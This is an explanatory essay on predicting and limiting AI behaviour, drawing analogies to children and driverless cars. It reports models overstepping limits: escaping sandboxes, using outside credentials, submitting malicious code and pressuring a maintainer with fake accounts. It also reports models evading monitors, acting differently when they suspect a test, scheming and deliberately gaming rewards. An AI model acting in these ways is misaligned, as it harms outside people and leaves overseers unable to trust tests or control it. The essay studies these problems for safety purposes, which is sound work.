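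The violation on 12 January had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin. The car then sent a question to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

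On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the correction had worked. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished updating its cars. It hasn't yet decided whether the correction failed or the later incidents had other causes. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Part of that time was the summer holiday, but schools had been open for more than two months of the autumn, so the lack of citations is some evidence of improvement.

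### Waymo's record as a whole

A driver can have one bad habit and still be much safer than average. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
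| With a serious injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| With an airbag going off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

By this count, Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo chose the method, which involves estimating how many human crashes are never reported to the police. But an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found nearly the same difference in injuries. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 and reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had. In Austin, Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough for a police report was 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample was small.

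These injury rates include passing a school bus only if the car hits someone. So a city's injury rate could be very low even if every car has a fault that will eventually injure a child. In a crash unrelated to the school-bus cases, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, and NHTSA is investigating. That crash counts toward the injury rate, which is still far below the human rate.

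### Twelve hundred replies a week

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Suppose a model gives one harmful reply a week for every million users. A single user would wait about 19,000 years, on average, to receive one, but with 1.2 billion users the model would give 1,200 a week, or more than 62,000 a year.

If 1.2 billion people each consulted a human adviser instead, and those advisers made mistakes equally rarely, they would also give 1,200 harmful replies a week. But the advisers would go wrong for many different reasons, so they wouldn't all get worse at the same time. A bad update to a shared model could raise the rate a hundredfold in two days, to 120,000 harmful replies a week.

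Second opinions are also less useful when every copy has the same fault. A patient who doubts one doctor can ask another, who probably has different blind spots, but a user who opens a new conversation with the same chatbot is consulting the same adviser again.

### One correction for every copy

A developer who corrects a model can also correct every copy, so a mistake by one copy can lead to a fix that keeps the others from making it. Parents don't have this advantage, since teaching one child not to bite doesn't teach the child next door. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people in about a day, and Waymo corrected its fleet in 12 days.

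Waymo's response to flooding is a good example. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in which a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. On 20 April 2026, one of Waymo's cars met a flooded road. The same day, the company tightened the weather limits on where its cars could drive and updated their maps, and NHTSA confirms that every affected car had this interim protection by then. Waymo didn't yet have a permanent fix, but it could keep the whole fleet away from a dangerous situation while it looked for one.

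This only works if the developer has understood the fault, or at least knows which situations to avoid. Better software for judging when to move wouldn't have prevented the violation on 12 January, because the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. A correction is also an update, so any new mistake in it will reach every copy as quickly as the original fault did.

### Releasing an update in stages

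Developers can reduce this risk with a staged release. They first give a new version to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and compare the results with everyone else's. If nothing goes wrong, they gradually increase the share. Otherwise, they roll back the update before most people have received it.

With 1.2 billion users, a first stage of 1% would be 12 million people. At one harmful reply a week per million users, they would receive 12 in the first week, compared with 1,200 if everyone got the update at once. If the developer noticed the problem and rolled back the update, it would have prevented 99% of that week's harm.

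It might well not notice. The 12 replies would be scattered among the conversations of 12 million people, most of whom would have no complaint. If the old version had been producing ten such replies in a group that size, an increase to 12 would look like chance. A smaller trial would be even less informative, because with 100,000 users there is about a 90% chance that a week would pass without one harmful reply.

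Adding users to a trial doesn't help reveal harm that takes longer than the trial to appear. If a lonely man becomes delusional after two months of encouragement, a two-week trial will show only that he was satisfied. OpenAI admitted a similar problem with the April update, saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

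A trial also covers only the situations that come up while it lasts. Cars that get new software in July will encounter few school buses before the autumn, and in a dry month they won't encounter a flood. Waymo's August release took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, and the first case that Waymo traced to the fault came after that.

Corrections can go out in stages too, which makes them safer but slower. Waymo began installing its school-bus correction on 5 November and had not finished when the last of the 12 citations came nine days later. OpenAI could replace its update faster partly because it was restoring a version people had already used.

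Trials are worst at finding harm to people who aren't users. A passenger in a Waymo car that drives past a stopped school bus gets to work a little sooner and may give the ride a good rating, but the ratings don't include the children waiting to cross. Austin could count the violations because its school buses carried cameras.

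## Sandbox tests of frontier models, and whether good behaviour carries over

A developer can also look for a model's faults before anyone uses it by running it in a sandbox, a test environment with no real users. Developers let a model practise in the sandbox so that its mistakes have no effect outside it while training corrects them. They also watch what the model does there to predict how it will act with real money, files and people.

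A sandbox lets a model practise safely as long as it contains the effects of the model's mistakes. To predict what the model will do outside, testers also need it to behave in the sandbox as it would elsewhere. Similarly, a padded playroom prevents bruises however the children behave, but a father can learn there whether his son will hit his cousins at Christmas only if the boy plays as he would at his grandmother's.

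### Sandboxes that leaked

Sandboxes failed to contain AI models several times in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three tests of hacking skill in which Claude had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

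Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, which the first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. In all four, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the environment to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. Such leaks therefore seem to be rare, at least among the tests that Anthropic keeps records of.

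If Claude believed its instructions, it was mistaken about where it was, like a small child who takes a real pistol for a toy. That excuse is weaker for an incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for dangerous abilities. In July, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says this caused no real-world harm.

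Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So a sincere mistake about what was real can explain only some of its behaviour. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

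AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. It now argues that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". This is the right standard for practice, because a test's safety can't depend on the good behaviour being tested.

The standard gets harder to meet as models improve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which researchers told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes while a monitoring program checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The figure for the newest model in the study, which AISI identifies only by a code name, was 32%.

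These percentages exclude refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16 of every 100 runs there ended in an unnoticed escape. AISI tested a pre-release version without the model's usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Stronger sandboxes therefore still help, but this year's model may escape from a sandbox that contained last year's.

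### A deliberately weakened sandbox

AISI's experiment measured whether a model can get out of a sandbox when told to. Parents worry more about whether a child will take the biscuits when the tin is open and nobody has said anything. Anthropic tested something closer to this before it released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. It ran its models through a set of scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how many involved a model using files or credentials (passwords and similar keys) from outside the sandbox (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

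| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, describes the result as a lower tendency to escape, and a model can be able to escape without doing so. Mythos 5.2 is also better at hacking than its predecessors, so its low escape rate can't be explained by a lack of ability, as a toddler's harmlessness can.

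The drop from 39% to about 3% is too large to be chance, unless there were only a handful of scenarios. The difference between the two newer models means very little, since it amounts to two scenarios in 1,000. A 3.1% rate is still not negligible for an agent that often comes across stray passwords. If the agent met 20 such situations, each with the same independent risk, it would have about a 47% chance of overstepping at least once.

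The cause of the drop is also unclear. Anthropic may have trained the newer models better, or those models may have more often identified the gap in the sandbox as a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about which explanation accounts for its successors' better behaviour.

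Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as low. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long outside review of the company's safety report, tentatively agrees but objects to another of the report's risk ratings.

### When a model suspects a test

In pre-release testing, AISI found that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, though this doesn't mean it concluded that it was. Other companies' models have shown similar behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts, and that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching.

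An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of the situations it suspects are tests and in 20% of those it thinks are real. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will see it break the rule in about 1.8% of them. If it suspects a test in only 5% of its real work, it will break the rule there about 19% of the time, more than ten times as often as in testing.

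The same 96% would be harmless if the model acted identically whether or not it suspected anything. So the important quantity is how much suspicion changes its behaviour, which we can't learn from how often it is suspicious.

Testers could look only at the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion of being tested. If it voiced suspicion in 96% of 1,000 runs, they would have 40 left. If the true violation rate were 3%, they would expect about one violation in those 40 and have about a 30% chance of seeing none. The model may also have been suspicious in some of the 40 without writing it down.

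Models don't always behave better when they suspect a simulation. Mythos 5 attacked real people after persuading itself that they were simulated, and in the simulated shops a model skipped a payment because the customer wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They are right, because a model that misbehaves whenever it thinks nothing is real will do harm each time it is wrong. Good behaviour from a suspicious model is weaker evidence, since the suspicion may be causing it.

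### More realistic tests, and looking inside

Testers can make a test harder to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal that a scenario is a test. For example, a model could recognise that a company is fake if all its e-mails date from the same morning.

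The most realistic test is real work, which can hurt people. AISI's July exercise was realistic in one respect, its use of the real internet, which is how a real maintainer became a target. A model exposed to thousands of convincing fake people might also become quicker to treat a real person as fake, but it would take an experiment to find out.

Researchers can also look for test awareness in a model's internals. At Anthropic, an investigator reviews test transcripts with tools that give a partial reading of what the model represents internally, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the awareness to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of transcripts scored that high for Mythos 5.2,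 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

This method can catch suspicion that a model never puts into words, which is an advantage over reading its reasoning. But as cheema points out, Anthropic reports little or nothing about whether suspecting a test made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. A model that mentions the possibility of a test and then does its job honestly could get the same score as one that behaves well only because it suspects a test.

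Test awareness was clearly more common in Mythos 5.2 than in Opus 5.5, yet the two models used outside files or credentials about equally often in the weakened sandbox. This slightly suggests that awareness doesn't fully explain their low rates. However, the scores come from different tests, and cheema doesn't list Mythos 5, which would be the most useful comparison.

A more direct experiment would give a model the same task many times, include the clues that reveal a test in only half the runs, and compare the results. If the two halves matched, developers could worry much less about the 96%. Anthropic already asks for this consistency in its document on how Claude should behave. Claude may say that it suspects a test, but the document calls it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". People who handle guns similarly learn to treat every gun as loaded, which protects others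 if they wrongly believe a gun is empty.

Developers can also check predictions against what happens after release. Anthropic monitors a share of its models' work and reported no overtly malicious actions or long-running strategic deception by Mythos 5.1. But an outside tester saw the same model read files outside its sandbox, which Anthropic rated as a minor incident. Records of real work avoid the artificiality of tests, but they come too late to prevent the first serious mistake, and monitoring can miss things.

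### Safe and dangerous inputs

Even a test that no model could recognise would be incomplete, because testers can only offer temptations that would do tolerable harm if the model gave in. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith centres an essay on this problem in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He calls a situation a dangerous input if it gives the AI an option that could cause a catastrophe, and a safe input otherwise. In a talk in September 2025, he counted an input as dangerous only if the option had a real chance of taking power away from all of humanity. By this standard, even the deletion of PocketOS's database happened on a safe input, since people could recover and change the system afterwards.

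Carlsmith assumes that some AI will eventually face a dangerous input, one that gives it an option people are relying on it to turn down. They can't test it beforehand by offering it the option, because if it accepts, nobody will be able to retrain it. So they have to infer what it will do from its behaviour on safe inputs, and the inference has to be right the first time. He calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

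Parents of learner drivers face a much milder version of this problem. Crashes increase sharply when the adult gets out of the car, but most are small enough for the teenager to learn from. Christiano's low-stakes setting excludes dangerous inputs by definition, so the continual retraining that works there doesn't help here.

The AI has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will really meet, not in every imaginable situation. Passing the first of these is some evidence that its developers' methods work, and the AI can then help them prepare for the next. But it still has to handle each new kind of dangerous input well on the first try.

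Carlsmith thinks the inference might not be so hard on its own. In his account, five further problems make it harder.

Even on safe inputs, developers may be unable to tell whether an AI is behaving well, for instance because its work is too complicated to follow. They may then reward it for lies or cheating they didn't detect. Carlsmith adds that we don't know which flaws in training lead to which kinds of bad behaviour later. An AI that learned to cheat on its tasks wouldn't necessarily try to take over the world.

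Developers may also recognise bad behaviour without being able to train it away. Users can still trick models into obviously breaking rules that the models are able to follow.

A third problem is a shortage of suitable test situations. A task that takes many months can't appear in training thousands of times, and nobody can yet show an AI what the world would look like if someone had cured cancer.

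The AI may also undermine the test by behaving well on purpose so that people will trust it with more power. Carlsmith is mostly concerned with this behaviour, which is called scheming. On safe inputs, a scheming AI would look the same as a trustworthy one, so good results would not distinguish them. Carlsmith considers this the hardest part of the problem. Scientists rarely face it, because the things they study don't usually try to deceive them.

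Finally, developers understand little of what goes on inside a model. AISI's December results suggest that this is getting worse in one respect, because models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the study had managed problems that would take about six minutes.

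### Why safe tests run out

The shortage of tests gets worse as an AI becomes more capable, because situations that used to be safe become dangerous. Chatting with a weak model is safe, but if a future AI were extremely good at manipulating people, a long conversation with a tester could be dangerous. If it were good enough at hacking, even running it on a computer with ordinary security could be dangerous. In the extreme case, developers would have no safe way to study a new AI before exposing it to options that it must refuse.

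AISI's July incident is a small example of the same process. AISI had normally left internet access on during its tests, presumably because earlier models did nothing alarming with it. With Mythos 5, the same setup put real people at risk, though the incident came nowhere near a catastrophe, and AISI had to stop using it.

Extra protection can slow this down. A better sandbox makes some dangerous inputs safe again by preventing catastrophic options from succeeding. Carlsmith compares an AI to an office worker who could embezzle money. The company relies on security and laws that deter theft, as well as the worker's virtue. Developers can likewise plan for an AI that may be untrustworthy by having people and other systems check and block its actions, as a stand-in for the supervision a child gets.

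### Grounds for hope

Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. People sometimes predict behaviour at high stakes from behaviour at low stakes, and they are usually right. Engineers have done something similar with machines. The first moon landing succeeded without a full rehearsal, as it had to.

The example of Bob gives us less reason to trust a new AI model than it seems to, because our confidence in a friend rests on more than his record of small kindnesses. Most adults have had plenty of chances to kill somebody, with a kitchen knife or on a railway platform, and very few have done it. Bob is human too, so their record is evidence about him. A new AI model has no comparable population to judge it by, and the record of older, related models is mixed, as the 39% for Mythos 5 shows.

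Carlsmith's better argument is that researchers can test an AI far more thoroughly than anyone could test Bob. Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and ethics rules out many of them. Researchers can put an AI through an enormous range of safe situations at computer speed. When they find bad behaviour such as blackmail, they can vary one detail at a time until they know what triggers it. They can also repeat the tests after every change in training. Carlsmith thinks developers might soon have better grounds for trusting a roughly human-level AI with the option of taking over the world than for trusting a human with it, though he adds that this would still not be good enough.

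The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If a developer runs a million independent tests and sees no failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million. That is much stronger evidence than employers have about job applicants. But the figure applies only to situations like those in the tests, which by definition exclude dangerous inputs, so an AI that was waiting for a real opportunity to do harm would pass every test.

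Good behaviour in mass testing is therefore strong evidence against ordinary faults, such as a weakness for flattery or a habit of using passwords the model happens to find, but weak evidence against deliberate deception. To rule out deception, researchers would have to look inside the model or avoid giving it a motive to deceive.

Carlsmith also expects AI to do much of this research. Testing on such a scale needs more labour than people can supply, and AI systems can already search for situations in which another model misbehaves. But an AI that shares the fault it is looking for might miss it, and a scheming AI might cover for the model it is testing. Anthropic used Claude to search 481 million of Claude's own transcripts, more than people could have read, but the first, smaller search overlooked an incident.

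Carlsmith's later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, gives another reason for optimism: models already behave fairly well in many situations that were not in their training. He complains that people who count each strange failure as evidence that alignment is hard often don't count the good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. He also argues that an AI that safely follows instructions doesn't need perfect values. It only has to refuse certain actions, just as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use without seeing pictures as we do. Carlsmith, who mentions that he is about to start a job at Anthropic, still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on this in AIs smarter than people.

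The good cases count as evidence, but nearly all of them come from safe inputs, so they are evidence that good behaviour carries over from one safe situation to another. Whether it carries over to dangerous situations depends mostly on why the model behaved well. We can't always tell this from its record, because models that behave well for different reasons can have identical records.

Low-stakes behaviour still has some predictive value. Mythos 5 behaved worst of the three models in Anthropic's weakened sandbox, and it also targeted real people in AISI's exercise. For learner drivers too, a bad record under supervision was a useful warning, though a good one guaranteed little. One model is a very small sample, but both cases suggest that developers can use a sandbox to reject a model with more confidence than they can use it to approve one.

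### Why children rarely face this problem

Children, too, behave differently when they think someone is watching. But parents still learn a lot about them, partly because small children are bad at hiding things and nobody can keep up an act for fifteen years. Children's power also grows slowly, so parents rarely have to predict far ahead how they will behave.

Suppose the worst harm a child could do rises from $10 at birth to $10 million at 16, when he starts driving. That is about 20 doublings, or one roughly every ten months. His parents can see how he handles each small increase in power, and correct him while his mistakes are only slightly worse than before. An AI agent that gets access to a company's bank account can go through all 20 doublings overnight.

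An owner could extend an agent's permissions just as gradually, but each new version of the model would make part of the agent's record out of date. Small steps also don't remove Carlsmith's problem if one of them leads to a mistake nobody can recover from. Children never reach that step, because even a badly brought-up adult with a gun can't overpower everyone else, so the rest of humanity doesn't depend on parents being right about a child.

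## Proposals to keep AI weak until it can be trusted

Some people want to limit AI's abilities until they have better reasons to trust it, so that its power grows as gradually as a child's.

One proposal, from an AI forum, is the "infant AI". It is modelled on babies, who start with very little strength, intelligence or judgement and gain all three at roughly the same pace. By the time people have power over others, they have usually behaved responsibly for years. A brilliant AI confined to a computer with no machines to control lacks physical power but not intelligence, so it might work out how to escape, or pretend to be harmless until somebody lets it out. An infant AI would therefore begin no cleverer than a person, and would get more intelligence and responsibility as its judgement improved.

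Limiting an AI's intelligence until it can be trusted addresses a risk that narrow permissions miss, which is that a clever agent may find a password nobody meant to give it, as the one at PocketOS did. The proposal's weakness is that it assumes judgement will keep pace with intelligence. Even in people, judgement can lag behind ability, as when teenagers can handle a car long before they have good judgement in traffic. With an AI, someone would have to measure its judgement before each increase in intelligence, and a model might behave well only because it detected signs of a test.

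### Raising a model

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that people build a childlike machine and educate it, as Drechsler and Plump recall in *Formal Raising* (2026). Roland Aydin and colleagues offer a modern version in *From Model Training to Model Raising*. They argue that a clever prompt or a little more training can easily remove values that developers add after pre-training.

Aydin and colleagues would rewrite the training text so that the model learns values along with knowledge. The text of *Moby Dick*, for example, would appear within an account by someone who says "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*" and then reads it. The model would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the forest. Simple definitions of honesty would come early, and hard dilemmas in medicine or journalism much later. They hope this would make it hard for the model to use its knowledge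 without its values.

The paper offers almost no evidence for this. It is a position paper with no experiments of its own, and it cites one earlier study, on using human feedback during pre-training, as encouraging. A fair test would train two models on the same facts, using the rewritten text for only one, and then try equally hard to corrupt both.

Even if model raising succeeded in giving a model good dispositions, the model would still leave training at full strength. It would also have had very little practice. It would have predicted thousands of stories in which a child learns not to hit, but it would never have been in a situation where it could hit someone.

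Drechsler and Plump would add explicit rules that a computer can check. Their small demonstration program gives protection of life a priority of 100 and truthfulness 50, so if an attacker asks where someone is, it ranks lying above telling the truth. It also reports when the rules don't settle a case. But the program needs a correct description of each action. The agent that deleted 48,000 files in September apparently thought it was clearing out an old copy, so a rule against destroying the user's files would not have stopped it.

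### OpenAI's proposal

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed agreed limits on superintelligence for the whole industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises the proposal's two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how far AI may exceed people, which can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

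The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested that developers could stop at the limit until they had, for example, a successor to the programs that now monitor models by reading their written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

This is a little like graduated licensing for drivers, but no one has defined the test. Constantin points out that OpenAI's post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to those that didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment on the post, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because OpenAI has at least proposed something to measure.

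### Perplexity

The suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that, 1/4, is their geometric mean. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1.

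Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once their loss reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%. These gains multiply with each token, so the better model assigns the correct text of a 100-token passage about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

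*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this kind of prediction, and that other techniques mainly harness it. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones and suspects that nobody is testing for them yet. The main attraction of limiting perplexity is that it would hold back abilities nobody has foreseen, whereas a ban on a particular dangerous skill requires somebody to have thought of that skill.

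### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but raised three objections to a limit based on loss.

The first is that it misses much of what makes models capable. After pre-training, developers improve a model by reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. Perplexity describes the model before this stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures, with capability on an index that Anthropic uses:

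| Model | Loss after pre-training | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

OpenAI's curve shows the same thing over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that pre-training barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Pre-training has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit on it would restrict more now than it would have then. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already warned that laws based on the scale of pre-training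 might miss progress made in other ways.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that capping pre-training would leave about 52% of the progress, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. The estimate comes from 19 models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, newer ones gained 6.9 points a year on a general capability index, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the leading companies' models. Under a cap, those companies would also put more work into the later stages of training, so the real slowdown could be smaller.

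Kaplan also objects that a loss figure is easy to game, because developers can shift it by changing how they train the model or format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. If a model never writes the letter Z, it gives Z a probability of zero. A single Z in the test then reduces the geometric mean of the model's probabilities to zero and makes its perplexity infinite, so an extremely capable model would be rated as hopeless. Auditors would catch this trick, but they might miss a subtler one. There may sometimes be no clear line between gaming the measure and training a model in a new way.

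Honest developers can get misleading figures too, because perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models both give a certain word a probability of 1/16. One treats it as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 16. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. This problem is fairly easy to fix, and Ivanov corrected for it.

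Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns to predict human writing picks up people's habits, good and bad. Reinforcement learning might be more dangerous because it teaches a model whatever raises its score, as when Cursor's coding model learned to send broken requests on purpose.

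Larsen and colleagues accept that the limit would cover only part of AI progress, but they think it would still be worth having and that developers could add further limits later. This answers the first objection well but the third less well, because in the meantime the limit might make models less trustworthy as well as weaker.

According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including general capability, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The second is closest to what keeps a learner's mistakes from doing much harm, because people can still stop a model that can't evade its monitors.

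### Checking the limit

Unlike a child's size, a model's capability is hidden from outsiders while a company uses the model only internally. Under the present proposal, each company would report its own score. The Rupture Brief points out that each company also measures capability on its own private code, so the scores aren't comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily put together a shared test. Auditing would be harder, because auditors would have to read a company's training programs and data, and perhaps train its model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Kaplan's post raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

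Without such checks, a cautious developer has to trust its rivals. OpenAI wrote that it had paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. One company's caution can be short-lived. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but released only a small version, for fear of misuse. Two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model that August, and OpenAI released the original in November. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless. Few graduates could afford to copy a leading model today, but a rival company could.

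A limit also doesn't stop researchers from finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues call the unused progress an overhang. Suppose that every six months better methods double what a training run can achieve, and that a limit lasts two years. When it ends, a developer could use a sixteenfold improvement at once, whereas children gain strength gradually. The study of fatal crashes at 18 raised a similar worry, that protection might only postpone mistakes.

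Larsen and colleagues answer that the delay is still useful if people spend it on safety research, and that developers could lift the limit gradually. They would also limit research into more efficient pre-training, so that less overhang builds up. This would help, but an auditor would find this second limit even harder to check, since a new training method can exist as a page of notes.

### Holding back only the dangerous parts

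A developer might be able to keep a model weak only in dangerous subjects. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full training data and some with documents relevant to biological weapons removed. The filtered models knew much less about biological weapons than the unfiltered ones and did as well on unrelated tests.

They then tried to train the missing information back into the filtered models. The protection withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as earlier methods withstood. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for model raising, though the models were small. However, a filtered model could still use the missing information if somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool. An agent that can search the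 internet may therefore also need restrictions on what it can find.

Filtering works best for knowledge that few honest jobs require. Knowledge of lying would be much harder to filter out, because a model that knew nothing about lies would be easy to cheat. Claude Opus 4.8 lied less than its predecessor in the simulated shop, but it sent far more money to fraudulent wholesalers. AI agents have needed no rare knowledge to make most of their moral mistakes so far.

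Developers can also build a strong model and give only vetted users access to it. This leads to fewer mistakes and fewer opportunities for misuse. If a model gives one harmful reply a week per million users, it would give one about every 19 years with 1,000 users. But vetting checks the user's intentions and doesn't change the model's. PocketOS's founder would have passed any reasonable check. So would the UK's AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test. Vetted experts may also give a model more dangerous work than the public would, so each mistake can do more harm.

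### Whether a weak AI is worth having

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, doubts that anyone can separate the safe parts of general intelligence from the dangerous ones. A robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need to act without constant guidance, set its own smaller goals, and cope with situations nobody planned for. An agent that can do this can also disobey and deceive. Minai concludes that the best we can hope for is behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, which is about what we expect of other people.

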